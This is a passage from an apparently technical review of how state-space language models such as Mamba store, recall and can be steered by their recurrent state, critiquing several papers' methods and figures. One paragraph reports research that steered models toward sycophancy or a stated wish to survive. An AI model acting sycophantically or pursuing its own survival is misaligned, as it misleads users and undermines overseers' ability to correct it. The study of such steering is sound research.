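| 370 million | 20.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| 780 million | 9.0% | 12.6% | 12.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 22.7% | 27.7% | 23.3% |

Using one Gramian alone can work nearly as well as using both, but which one varies between models. Using both was safer, though it helped less than the extreme cases of unread and unwritten directions might suggest.

Compression raises perplexity more for longer texts. With a quarter of the state and an equal split, perplexity rose by about 4 percent on average for texts of 16 tokens and by 21.7 percent for texts of 2,048. We would expect this if the lost directions mostly hold older material.

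### Most of the energy holds little of the content

In a typical Mamba-2 head, a single direction holds 87 to 93 percent of the state's energy, depending on the model. Shang and colleagues found that this direction aligns with the average write map of its layer (median cosine 0.88 to 0.95) and recurs across texts. They call it bias-like because it resembles a constant that the layer adds regardless of the input. The outputs draw on more than ten times as many directions.

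For example, suppose ten tokens each write 1 to the first coordinate of the state, and one of them, a name, also writes 0.5 to the second. If nothing decays, the state is (10, 0.5). The second coordinate holds only 0.25 percent of the energy but all the evidence that the name occurred. If an ordinary token replaces the name, a read map of (1, 0) still returns 10, while the output of (0, 1) drops from 0.5 to 0.

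Summarising this state by its leading direction would keep 99.75 percent of the energy but lose the name. Comparing states by angle would also fail, because (10, 0.5) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 0.999. Nearly constant vectors caused the same difficulty for Wagh and Singh's grammar probe. A linear probe can in principle give a weak direction a large weight, but removing the average state and rescaling the remaining directions first should make that weight much easier to learn.

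Low energy in a direction also makes its reading sensitive to small errors in the read vector. For example, reading the state (10, 0.5) with (0.1, 1) instead of (0, 1) gives 1.5 instead of 0.5. Nazari and Rusch (2026) prove in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* that, for states of full column rank, a relative error in the read map can grow by as much as the ratio of the state's largest singular value to its smallest. That ratio is at least 1/√u, where u is the state's total energy divided by the product of its strongest direction's energy and the number of available directions. In a DeltaNet with 370 million parameters, u averaged 0.053. For a head with that value, the worst-case error growth is at least fourfold.

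These results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who measured nearly full rank in about half the heads of Qwen3-Next. However, the architectures differ, and so do the measures. Sun and colleagues count all but the tiniest singular values, so a state with one singular value of 10 and 127 of 0.1 has rank 128, even though its leading direction holds nearly 99 percent of the energy.

The important directions in Mamba-2 also mix coordinates. Eight balanced directions per layer captured 86 to 90 percent of the squared Hankel singular values in Shang and colleagues' models, while the eight best coordinates captured 29 to 43 percent. A researcher who interprets one coordinate at a time would therefore usually see fragments of several signals.

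Individual balanced directions are not reliable units of meaning either. When Shang and colleagues recalculated them from different texts, some turned by as much as 90 degrees. Beyond the leading direction, many Hankel singular values are nearly equal, so a slight change in the data can mix their directions. The 64-dimensional subspaces were more stable, overlapping by 76 to 91 percent, compared with 50 percent for random subspaces. Perplexity at half the state also hardly changed with the choice of texts. Findings about the whole subspace can therefore apply across sample texts even if its individual directions change.

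### Recall depends on a few layers

To find which layers held the five-digit number, Shang and colleagues reduced one layer at a time to eight directions and left the others unchanged. In the 130-million-parameter model, reducing layer 4 lowered recall by 67 percentage points, from 76%. Reducing layer 14 lowered it by 45 points and layer 10 by 34, while no other layer lowered it by more than 5. The larger models had similarly small groups of sensitive layers.

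These layers have unusually flat spectra, meaning their Hankel singular values fall off slowly. In layer 4, directions beyond the 32nd account for 36 percent of the total, compared with about 3 percent in a typical layer. Most layers keep little more than a running average of the text, which doesn't record which number went with which key. SPAR does better because it gives the flat layers a larger budget, and it does so without measuring recall. Shuffling SPAR's budget among the layers reduced recall to 3 percent or less.

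They then fixed the total at a quarter of the state and varied how much of it the three sensitive layers received.

| Directions in each sensitive layer | Perplexity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (equal split) | 31.61 | 0% |
| 64 | 29.20 | 8.3% |
| 96 | 28.61 | 42.7% |
| 112 | 28.67 | 52.1% |

Perplexity changes by 2 percent between 64 and 112 directions, while recall changes by a factor of six. Perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on an exact detail from much earlier. If one token in a thousand does, and its log-probability drops by 5, perplexity rises by only 0.5 percent. Someone who checked a reduced state by perplexity alone could wrongly conclude that the discarded directions didn't matter.

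Recall also involves more than one ability. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, depended most on layers 19 and 20 in the 130-million-parameter model. At half the state, SPAR gave that model lower perplexity than an equal split did, but also lower LAMBADA accuracy (32.0 percent versus 37.1 percent). A variant that reserves state for the layers LAMBADA needs raised accuracy to 40.4 percent. At a quarter of the state, however, this variant retrieved none of the five-digit numbers, while plain SPAR retrieved 42.7 percent. Hankel singular values rank directions by their effect on a layer's output, and each task uses that output differently.

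### State reduction in the delta-rule family

Nazari and Rusch found a similar gap between perplexity and recall in Gated DeltaNet. A rotation would be awkward in this model because the convolution before the recurrence filters each coordinate separately. They instead delete whole coordinates from the keys and queries (the write and read maps), which also lets the smaller model use the same fast software. One of their methods keeps the coordinates whose recorded values are as independent as possible. Another uses gradients to estimate how much each coordinate affects the training loss.

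The 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on WikiText-2 fell from 16.8 to 16.3 after half the state was removed and the model was briefly trained further. The improvement probably comes from the extra training, which the original model did not receive. Even removing coordinates at random gave a perplexity of only 16.9. But the model's success rate at finding a sentence hidden in 4,000 tokens fell from 81.3 percent to 61.9 percent with the independence method and 65.7 percent with the gradient method. This drop is consistent with *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, which identifies state size and model width as the main limits on recall in Mamba.

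Nazari and Rusch halved the state of Mamba-Codestral-7B, a Mamba-2 model, without retraining it, and the result depended heavily on how they chose the coordinates. Perplexity rose from 14.5 to 16.7 with the gradient method, to 17.6 with the independence method and to 25.7 when they ranked coordinates by weight size.

Nazari and Rusch halved the state of the Gated DeltaNet layers in the hybrid model Qwen3.5 9B and retrained those layers, leaving the attention layers unchanged. This model, by contrast, still found the hidden sentence every time, and its score on RULER, a broader set of long-text tests, fell from 93.9 to 93.6. Nazari and Rusch suggest that the attention layers are responsible for the recall. If so, the directions that hold a retrievable fact in a purely recurrent model may hold nothing comparable in a hybrid, and a researcher would also have to look for the fact in the attention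 layers.

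## Measuring which tokens and which modes matter for a given input

Hankel singular values rank state directions by their average importance over many texts. To explain one answer, a researcher needs to know which tokens and which modes mattered on that text. The Influence Score of Mabrok and Zafari ranks tokens, and a decomposition by Bhattacharya ranks modes. Both methods freeze the gates, so their results describe one recorded run.

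### The Influence Score

With the gates frozen, adding 1 to the signal x_k that token k writes changes a later output y_j by C_j A_j … A_(k+1) B_k. The Influence Score adds up the sizes of these changes over the output at token k and all later ones:

I_k = |C_k B_k| + |C_(k+1) A_(k+1) B_k| + |C_(k+2) A_(k+2) A_(k+1) B_k| + …

Computing every term separately takes time proportional to the square of the text's length. For a single mode with positive decays, one backward pass gives the same result. It starts at the last token L with q_L = |C_L| and continues with

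q_k = |C_k| + A_(k+1) q_(k+1), I_k = q_k |B_k|

Here q_k is the total effect that adding 1 to the state at token k has on outputs from token k onwards. Suppose a text has three tokens, all write and read maps equal 1, and the decay is 0.9 at the second token and 0.1 at the third.

| Token | Effect on y_1 | Effect on y_2 | Effect on y_3 | Influence Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.99 |
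| 2 | none | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | none | none | 1 | 1 |

Mabrok and Zafari's printed formula and algorithm both give 2.9, 2 and 1 instead. They mix two conventions, one in which an input enters the state immediately and another in which it enters a step later, and so omit one step of decay from every later effect. If the third token erased the state completely, the printed version would still give the second token a score of 2, although none of that token's contribution to the state would reach the third output.

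The printed algorithm has two other problems. It uses the write map without the timestep, although Mamba writes Δ_k B_k x_k. If two tokens have the same write map but timesteps of 0.1 and 2, the second writes 20 times as strongly, but the algorithm treats their writes as equally strong. It also takes absolute values for each mode before adding the modes. If two modes have equal decays, equal writes and read weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel in every output, but the algorithm counts both in full.

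### Six experiments on three models

Mabrok and Zafari computed the score for a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion, one of them trained on SlimPajama, a filtered dataset. They averaged scores over the prompt and the generated text. Most experiments used about ten prompts per category.

| What they varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Randomness of the generated text, five settings | Rank correlations of 0, 0.7 and −0.3 in the three models |
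| Type of prompt, five types | Highest type 11 to 27 percent above the lowest |
| Content words or function words | Content words 15 to 20 percent higher in the SlimPajama model |
| Depth of the layer | Last third of layers 6 to 11 times the first third |
| Position of the key information | Higher average when it came at the end |
| Typos and other small changes | Up 6.2 percent for typos in the smallest model; down 2 to 7 percent in the SlimPajama model |

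According to the paper's abstract, only the SlimPajama model ranks content words above function words, but according to the results section, all three models do. The experiment therefore can't support the abstract's claim that this ranking emerges only at scale. The paper also describes the score as rising systematically with prompt complexity, but later as stable across prompt types.

The abstract reports a strong recency bias, while the results section reports that early tokens score higher than late ones. Mabrok and Zafari based the recency claim on a comparison of whole prompts. In the SlimPajama model, prompts with the key information at the end averaged 282, and those with it at the start averaged 254. But the prompts also differed in wording, and an average over all tokens doesn't isolate the key ones. The claim about early tokens comes from comparing the prompt with the generated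 text.

The definition favours early tokens because they have more later outputs to affect. In a 40-token text with a constant decay of 0.9 and unit maps, the first token scores 9.85 and the last scores 1. Yet a unit change in the first token changes the final output by only 0.016, while the same change in the last token changes it by 1. A test for recency should therefore compare effects on the same output. Mabrok and Zafari advise users to put critical instructions at the end of a prompt. These scores don't establish that this helps, though it may, since Wang and colleagues found that a Mamba model retrieves late sentences more reliably.

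Comparisons between layers have a more basic problem, which is that Influence Scores depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the original Mamba, doubling the read map and the term that bypasses the state, then halving the matrix that projects the layer's output, would double all of a layer's scores without changing its behavior. The ratio of 6 to 11 between late and early layers therefore depends partly on this choice. Averaging over layers also gives the most weight to whichever layers have the largest scale. Removing layers and measuring the damage avoids this problem. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) did this for four sizes of Mamba and found the most important layers in a boundary pattern, not simply late in the network.

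The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Mabrok and Zafari propose that the average score grows with the logarithm of the parameter count, but they fit this relationship to only two model sizes. Their two models of equal size score 214 and 292 on reasoning prompts.

### The image version

Mabrok and Zafari first developed the score for image models, in a method called X-VMamba, which uses image patches instead of tokens. The score adds effects over all outputs because image classifiers of this kind average the outputs for all patches before choosing a class, so every output directly affects the decision. A language model instead predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. Earlier outputs of a layer can still matter, because later layers may carry their content forward, but they need not all be equally important.

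X-VMamba also has a faster version based on Gramians. For a mode with write weight B, read weight C and decay A at a given patch, this version computes C²B² / (1 − A²), as if that patch's coefficients applied forever. In the three-token example, this gives the second token 5.26 and the third 1.01. But a token's own decay acts on the state it receives, not on what it writes. The formula doesn't account for the third token erasing nine tenths of what the second wrote.

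Mabrok and Zafari tested only the version with the backward pass, on mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and microscope images of blood cells. High scores were spread widely in early layers and concentrated on fewer patches in deeper ones, often around lesions or unusual cells. This visual evidence doesn't show whether the diagnosis depends on a high-scoring region, even one that covers a lesion. Testing that would require masking the region and rerunning the classifier.

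### A gain, not controllability

The Influence Score measures gain, meaning how strongly inputs affect outputs, although Mabrok and Zafari call it a measure of controllability. The two-mode system is controllable with decays of 0.9 and 0.5, and a token followed by a long text scores 12. With both decays at 0.9, the system is uncontrollable, but the same token scores 20. When the coefficients are constant, engineers use the sum that gives this score to bound the output. With decays of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, if no input exceeds 1 in size, no output exceeds 12.

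The score also leaves out a token's effect through the gates. If each token in the three-token example writes 1, the final output is 1.19. If the third token's decay were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the final output would be 2.71. The third token has the lowest score, but its gate removes 1.52 from the output, more than the 1 its write adds.

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, credit the gates separately. They studied VMamba, an image classifier that scans image patches in four directions. Their method takes the difference between the class scores for an image and a reference image, such as random noise, and divides it among the parts of the computation. When two multiplied quantities both change, each gets the effect of its own change plus half of their joint effect. For example, if a decay rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the state it multiplies rises from 1 to 2, the product rises by 1.3, and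 the method assigns 0.6 to the decay and 0.7 to the state.

One test of the resulting maps replaced pixels with the average colour, starting with either the most or the least important. A good ranking produces a large gap between the two response curves. On 1,000 images, the gap for the smaller VMamba was 4.16, compared with 3.88 for MambaLRP, an earlier method that treats gates as constants, and 0.01 for a random ranking. For the larger model, the gaps were 3.81 and 3.72 respectively. Blurring the pixels instead nearly eliminated the advantage. Freezing the gates therefore seems to do little harm when the aim is to find important pixels in this model, although the two methods also differ in other ways. These VMamba models have only one state number per channel, so the result may not hold for larger states.

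The shares that Kakati and Puhan's method assigned to each mechanism added up exactly to the difference in class score between an image and its reference, but they predicted the effects of interventions poorly. Kakati and Puhan reset one mechanism at a time to its value on the reference image and compared the change in class score with that mechanism's share. With noise as the reference, the rank correlation was 0.29 for the content written to the state and −0.09 for the gates. For 250 images, they also stopped the state from carrying differences from one step to the next. The method had attributed 30 percent of the difference in class score to this memory, so removing it should have lowered the score, but the score rose by 29 percent of that difference.

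### Testing a token score

A correctly computed Influence Score measures only the total effect that a small change in what a token writes would have on one layer's outputs, with the recorded gates held fixed. The score is a rate per unit of signal, so a token that writes almost nothing can score highly. Testing whether the model's answer depends on the token requires changing the token or its path through the network.

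The standard tests of token scores remove or mask tokens and measure how the model's output changes. *Contribution Weights* (2026) evaluates token scores in transformers by removing the highest-scoring tokens, which should change the prediction a lot, and by keeping only those tokens, which should change it little. *DMDIntel* (2026) masks the most influential tokens and measures the drop in accuracy and confidence. Mabrok and Zafari report no such test. Their typo experiment changes the text, but it measures how the score changes, not whether the score predicts the model's behaviour.

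Removing a token from Mamba changes the gates as well as what the layer writes, so cutting a single path between tokens is a more precise test. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) wrote each layer's output as a weighted sum over tokens and set chosen weights to zero in nine consecutive layers. They used 672 facts that all their models completed correctly, such as the name of a company's owner. Cutting the path from the subject's tokens to the last token in the later middle layers made the right answer less likely in every model.

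In the original Mamba, cutting the last token's path to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. No explanation was given. A path can therefore strongly affect the output by lowering the probability of the correct answer. The Influence Score adds absolute values, so it can't distinguish such a path from a helpful one.

### Splitting a layer's output into modes

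Bhattacharya's method asks which modes carry a layer's output on a given passage. In the original Mamba, mode i of a channel contributes

m_(t,i) = g_t C_(t,i) h_(t,i)

to the output at token t, where g_t is the output gate. Adding the contributions of all modes, plus the term that bypasses the state, gives the channel's output exactly. The modes don't mix inside the recurrence, so removing one leaves the others' contributions unchanged.

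The method then multiplies the contributions of each pair of modes and adds the products over all tokens in the passage:

G_ij = Σ_t m_(t,i) m_(t,j)

The squared output error from dropping a set of modes is the sum of the entries of G whose row and column both belong to that set. Suppose three modes contribute 3, −2 and 1 at one token, and 1, −1 and 2 at the next. Then

G = [10, −7, 5; −7, 5, −4; 5, −4, 5]

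Dropping mode 1 alone causes a squared error of 10, and dropping mode 2 alone causes 5. Dropping both causes an error of only 10 + 5 − 7 − 7 = 1, because their contributions largely cancel. The diagonal of G holds each mode's energy, which does not include this cancellation. If only one mode can stay, ranking by energy keeps mode 1 and gives an error of 2, while keeping mode 3 would give an error of 1.

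For a channel with 16 modes, G has 136 distinct numbers, which give the exact error for all 65,536 possible subsets of modes. Bhattacharya checked the method by masking modes in every layer of five running models, keeping 4, 8 or 12 modes. Across 4,464 configurations, the measured error typically differed from the predicted error by about one part in a million, and by 36 parts in a million at worst. Since the formula is an algebraic identity, this agreement is evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't test a hypothesis about the models. The check also covers only the layer's own output, before the final projection.

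### The important modes change with the text

A method such as GHOST chooses one set of coordinates and uses it for every text. To test how a fixed choice affects error, Bhattacharya compared two ways of selecting modes, using 1,024-token passages from English prose, code and technical writing. The fixed selection ranked modes by their average energy on half of the passages and kept the top half. The passage-specific selection ranked them separately on each test passage. The migration gap is the error of the passage-specific selection divided by the error of the fixed one, so a gap of 1 means that choosing separately brings no benefit.

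In the most affected layer of each model, the gap was between 0.44 and 0.57, so choosing modes for the passage avoided up to about half the error of the fixed set. The result held for the original Mamba from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, for the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and for two Mamba-2 models. In the smaller Mamba models, the gap was largest between 60 and 75 percent of the way through the network, and the fixed set did almost as well as the passage-specific one in the final layers. The affected layers also spread their output over more modes, about five to eight per channel compared with two at the ends of the network.

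Part of this advantage comes from choosing modes on the same passage used to measure the error. Comparing which modes rank in the top half gives a more cautious estimate. In the 130-million-parameter model, the distance between the top sets was 0.22 for two halves of the same passage and 0.29 for passages of different types, where 0 means identical sets. In all 368 layers of the eight models, the sets differed more between types of text than within one type. But the between-type distance was typically only 1.15 to 1.32 times the within-type distance, below the threshold of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance. Because the difference is consistent but modest, most of the support comes from the migration gap and the interventions on the gates.

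Slow modes vary the most between passages in whether they rank in the top half. Bhattacharya scored this variation from 0, for a mode that is always in or always out, to 1, for a mode that is in half the time. Fast modes scored about 0.3 and the slowest tenth scored 0.78, which corresponds to being in the top half for roughly a quarter or three quarters of the passages. A slow mode accumulates writes over many tokens, so its contribution depends on more of the preceding text.

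A linear probe could also classify a passage as prose, code or technical text from a layer's mode energies. Its accuracy averaged 99.7 percent across layers, while a control with shuffled labels stayed near chance. The high accuracy is unsurprising, because such different kinds of text are easy to tell apart. It also doesn't mean that each type has its own set of important modes, since the important modes change within a type and even within a passage. When Bhattacharya chose one set of modes per type, the sets recovered only 2 to 6 percent of the possible gain over a single fixed set.

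### Which signal causes the change

The three signals that vary with the token are the write map, the read map and the timestep. Bhattacharya replaced each in turn with its average over the texts, recomputed the layer's contributions and measured the migration gap again. If a signal causes the change in important modes, holding it constant should bring the gap close to 1.

| Signal held at its average | Mamba, 130 million | Mamba-2, 130 million | Mamba-2, 780 million |
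|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Write map B_t | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Read map C_t | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Timestep Δ_t | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The values for Mamba are medians over the most affected layers, and those for Mamba-2 are medians over all layers. Fixing the write map removed most of the effect, fixing the read map removed some of it, and fixing the timestep made almost no difference. Fixing the write map also changes how much energy the layer outputs, but rescaling the output to its original energy changed the gap only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.968.

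The architecture helps explain this result. The modes in a Mamba channel share one timestep, which can favour one mode over another only because their decay rates differ. The write map has a separate entry for each mode, so it can direct a token's signal to some modes rather than others.

The evidence that the write map alone is sufficient is weaker. When Bhattacharya fixed the read map and the timestep and let the write map vary, the gap was 0.87. That is closer to the 0.96 that remains when the write map is fixed than to the original 0.70, although Bhattacharya calls the write map largely sufficient. The write map seems necessary for most of the effect, but much of the effect also depends on how the write map combines with the read map or the timestep.

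The timestep can still matter for memory despite this result. In the phonebook experiment by Yarden and colleagues, copying timesteps from one run to another improved recall. The timestep can determine how strongly a layer stores a fact even if it doesn't determine which modes carry the most energy over 1,024 tokens.

### What choosing modes for each passage could gain

Bhattacharya measured the effect on predictions by removing half the modes in every layer and computing perplexity. Choosing the modes separately for each passage required two passes over the same text, one to measure the modes' energies and another to compute perplexity with the low-energy modes removed.

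| Model | All modes | Fixed half | Half chosen on the same passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130 million | 12.38 | 14.16 | 11.84 |
| Mamba, 790 million | 8.05 | 8.78 | 7.75 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 6.82 | 7.43 | 6.66 |
| Falcon-Mamba, 7 billion | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.44 |
| Mamba-2, 130 million | 12.30 | 13.58 | 11.00 |
| Mamba-2, 780 million | 8.07 | 8.53 | 7.33 |

With modes chosen for each passage, every model predicted the text better than it did with all its modes. This improvement isn't available in practice, because the selection uses the tokens that the model then has to predict. The selection can hold far more information than the text contains. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, specifying 8 of 16 modes in each of about 37,000 channels takes about 500,000 bits, while a text of 1,024 tokens contains at most about 16,000.

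When Bhattacharya chose the modes on the first half of each passage and scored only the second half, the improvement over the full model disappeared. For the 130-million-parameter model, perplexity on the second half was 10.37 with all modes, 12.19 with the fixed set, 11.69 with the set chosen on the first half, and 10.14 with the set chosen on the second half itself. Choosing on the first half therefore gave about a quarter of the possible gain over the fixed set. For the 790-million-parameter model it gave 18 percent, and choosing on only the first 256 tokens gave less than a tenth in most models. The important modes change substantially over a few hundred tokens, so measurements from one part of a text soon stop being accurate.

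The accuracy lost by using a fixed set of modes also depends on the task. Keeping a fixed half of the modes in the 790-million-parameter model lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA from 63 to 41 percent. Using the scored passage to choose which modes to keep recovered 86 percent of that drop. Accuracy on two question-answering tests that rely little on long memory hardly changed with either selection.

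Some pruning methods rank modes by timestep activity. For the 130-million-parameter Mamba, this ranking gave a perplexity of 52.5, compared with 127 for random sets of modes. This fits the finding that the timestep hardly determines which modes matter.

### From one layer to the whole model

For a given passage, the decomposition gives the exact change in one layer's output when chosen modes are removed. The altered output changes the gates in later layers, so the errors from separate layers don't combine by any simple formula. Bhattacharya therefore measured perplexity directly instead of predicting it from G.

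In Mamba-2, the exact result ends even earlier, at the normalisation after the recurrence. The recurrence also doesn't single out one set of coordinates. Suppose a head has four coordinates, and prose uses the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) while code uses (0, 0, 1, 1). The two most important coordinates switch completely between the texts, but keeping those two directions preserves both. Some of the change that Bhattacharya found in Mamba-2 could be of this kind. To measure how much of the change remains when directions can mix coordinates, one could compute the balanced subspaces of Shang and colleagues separately for prose and code, then test each on the other.

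Mamba-3 rotates pairs of state coordinates, so single coordinates no longer evolve separately. The output is still a sum over coordinates, but a quarter-turn moves the value of one coordinate in a pair into the other. Ignoring a coordinate when reading the output is therefore different from deleting it from the state, and an analysis has to keep or remove whole pairs. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* set the rotation angles to zero in groups of consecutive layers of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Accuracy on LAMBADA fell sharply for many groups, while accuracy at completing known facts changed only a little. This intervention connects the rotations to the use of earlier context, which measuring energy alone cannot do.

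In a similar test, Endy and colleagues sorted each layer's channels by decay rate, then cut the path from a fact's subject to the last token in only some of them. Cutting it in the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as cutting it in all channels, while cutting it in the fastest third had little or no effect. This agrees with Bhattacharya's finding that slow modes respond most to the text, although channels are coarser units than modes.

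To test a mode ranking directly, researchers could combine the two approaches by selecting the modes with the most energy after a fact appears, setting them to zero in the state at that token, and letting the rest of the model run normally. As a control, they would zero an equal number of other modes with similar total energy. If the model lost that fact more often than in the control but kept other facts from the same text, the selected modes would have a specific role in remembering it. If both edits did equal damage, the ranking would show only where the layer's output is large.

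## Steering a model by changing its state

Steering edits a model's hidden state to change what the model writes. After token t, someone adds a vector d to a layer's state h_t, and the model continues from the new state. Zeroing a few modes to check whether the model forgets a fact is a similar kind of edit.

### How an edit spreads and fades

As long as the text stays the same, the edited layer's gates keep their recorded values. One token after the edit, the edited and unedited states differ by A_(t+1) d, and each further token multiplies that difference by its own decay. The output k tokens after the edit therefore changes by

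C_(t+k) A_(t+k) … A_(t+1) d

At the edited token itself (k = 0), the change is C_t d. The formula is exact for edits of any size, because the old state and the inputs contribute equally to both runs and cancel out. With a constant read map of (1, 1), four edits change the two-mode system's outputs as follows:

| Decays | Edit d | Same token | 1 later | 2 later | 3 later | 10 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
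| 0.9 and 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal decays, (1, −1) is an unobservable direction, so an edit of any size along it never changes an output. With decays of 0.9 and 0.5, the same edit still leaves the current output unchanged. But the 0.5 mode then decays faster than the 0.9 mode and stops cancelling it, so the effect on the output peaks three tokens later. Checking only the current output would miss this effect.

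A visible edit eventually fades, like everything else in the state. In a gated layer, how fast it fades depends on the timesteps of later tokens, so the same edit may last for a paragraph in one text and a single word in another.

Repeating the edit after every token counteracts the fading, but the edits accumulate. With decays of 0.9 and 0.5, adding (1, 1) each time produces a change that grows toward (10, 2), mostly in the slow mode. To hold the change at d, one adds d once and then adds (I − A_t) d after each later token to replace exactly what decayed. For d = (1, 1), each later addition is (0.1, 0.5).

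### Choosing an edit by least squares

Suppose someone wants to change the next few outputs by chosen amounts r. Stacking the rows C_t, C_(t+1) A_(t+1) and so on gives the time-varying observability matrix O, and the edit changes those outputs by O d. A least-squares edit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the edit's size:

|O d − r|² + λ|d|², which gives d = (OᵀO + λI)⁻¹ Oᵀ r

Here OᵀO is the observability Gramian for those tokens. This method can move the state in any direction, whereas minimum-energy control has to reach a state through the write map.

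For two modes with decays of 0.9 and 0.5, raising the current and next outputs by 1 each requires an edit of (1.25, −0.25) without a penalty on the edit's size. With decays of 0.9 and 0.89, the required edit is (11, −10), because the two modes affect the outputs in almost the same way. A penalty of λ = 0.01 reduces that edit to (0.55, 0.49), a twentieth of the size, and still raises the outputs by 1.05 and 0.94. The penalty helps because a very large edit may push the state far outside the range that real texts produce.

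The formula requires the decays and read maps of the tokens that come after the edit. These are known for a recorded text, but during generation they depend on which tokens the model produces. Steering is meant to change those tokens, and once it does, the prediction is no longer exact.

If the edited model reads a different next token, with decay A′ instead of A and write w′ instead of w, the edited and unedited states differ by

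A′d + (A′ − A)h + (w′ − w)

Only the first term carries the edit forward. The second comes from the change in how much the old state decays, and the third from the change in what the token writes. For example, suppose one mode has a value of 2 and the edit adds 1. The original token would have had a decay of 0.9 and written 1, but the new one has a decay of 0.5 and writes 3. The predicted difference with frozen gates is 0.9, while the actual difference is 0.5 − 0.8 + 2 = 1.7.

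In the layers above, whose gates depend on the edited layer's output, the prediction fails even before any generated token differs.

### State steering in trained models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran an early test of state steering in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5, another recurrent model with a matrix-valued state, on chat data. Each test question offered two answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy or a wish to survive. They recorded the state at the answer letter for both answers, averaged the states for each type of answer over many questions, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a multiple of this difference to the state changed both models' behaviour.

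Paulo and colleagues had first applied the same method to the residual stream, where it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Sycophancy and refusal barely changed in either model. Editing the residual stream and the state together usually worked slightly better than either edit alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They suggest this is because the residual-stream edit already changes the state. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the effects could also fail to add even if the two edits were independent.

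They also edited RWKV's state once, at the last token before its reply to "Tell me a story about dogs". An edit computed from a pair of instructions, one to use French and one to write in English, produced a story in French. Another, computed from instructions to write about hate and about love, produced a story about sullen, unfriendly dogs. These are single examples without success rates, and they don't show how long the edit itself lasted. Once the model has written a few French words, those words make more French likely, even if the edit has faded. Feeding the edited model a fixed English text and measuring how long French words stayed more likely would show how long the edit itself lasts.

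Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for places where an edit could change a recalled fact. They ran a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then again with Pelé as the subject. In the second run, they replaced one internal vector with its value from the first and measured how far the answer moved back towards basketball. Across 400 facts, replacing the residual vector at the subject's last token restored the original answer well in the early and middle layers. Replacing the recurrence's output had a strong effect only in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

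Replacing a vector can change everything computed from it afterwards, including later gates. To isolate one path, Sen Sharma and colleagues also fixed the recurrence's outputs at that token to their values from the Pelé run. Their method for inserting new facts changes the model's weights, so it affects every later text, whereas editing the state affects only the current run.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends a method for reading concepts from a model's internal vectors to recurrent states. One version includes the state's effect on later states, and a control version includes only the current output, the k = 0 term of the edit formula. Editing the state and the residual stream together raised the number of trials in which the edit controlled what the model reported from 114 to 333 of 335 in Mamba-2, and from 130 to 621 of 621 in NVIDIA's Nemotron. In Mamba-3,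 however, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, while editing both produced it in none. Adding a second edit can therefore cancel the first, and a method that works for one recurrent architecture may fail for its successor.

### Rescaling a bottleneck layer

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied internal values by constants instead of adding a vector. They first looked for a bottleneck, a layer that forces information through a small number of parameters. To find it, they split the network's weights into sparsely used parts and measured how evenly each layer relies on them. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba, this measure peaked at layer 20 of 24. Across five sizes of Mamba, they placed the bottleneck 83 to 90 percent of the way through the network.

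Within layer 20, they selected 668 of 768 coordinates whose values varied strongly across texts, and zeroed each in turn. For 435 coordinates, this lowered next-token accuracy by more than 2 percent, so they multiplied those by 5. They multiplied another 155, whose removal made little difference, by 2.

Mohan and colleagues call the edited vector the hidden state, but it has 768 numbers, the same as the width of the model's residual stream. One layer's recurrent state has 24,576 numbers (1,536 channels with 16 modes each). The method therefore seems to rescale the layer's output rather than its state. If so, layer 20's own state doesn't carry the change forward, and the method has to apply it again at every token.

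The reported gain averages 8.27 percent across seven models and six benchmarks, which cover question answering, reasoning, instruction following and retrieval from long texts. The models include Mamba-2, DenseMamba, Hyena, the steered Mamba and a redesigned Mamba. The method was tuned on general text, not on the benchmarks. In the small Mamba, accuracy rose from 84 to 92 percent at finding a hidden sentence and from 66.7 to 76 percent on a question-answering test. The gain on the tuning text was much smaller, from 47.0 to 48.5 percent.

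Some of the reported gains are hard to reconcile. For Mamba, the paper gives an average improvement of 23.32 percent, but the largest improvement, on the instruction-following test IFEval, is 17.5 percent. The two figures may use different measures. The control experiments raise a more serious problem.

| Change to the 130-million-parameter Mamba | Accuracy | Accuracy of unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
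| Amplify selected coordinates in layer 20 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Amplify selected coordinates in layer 19 | 69.0% | 72.5% |
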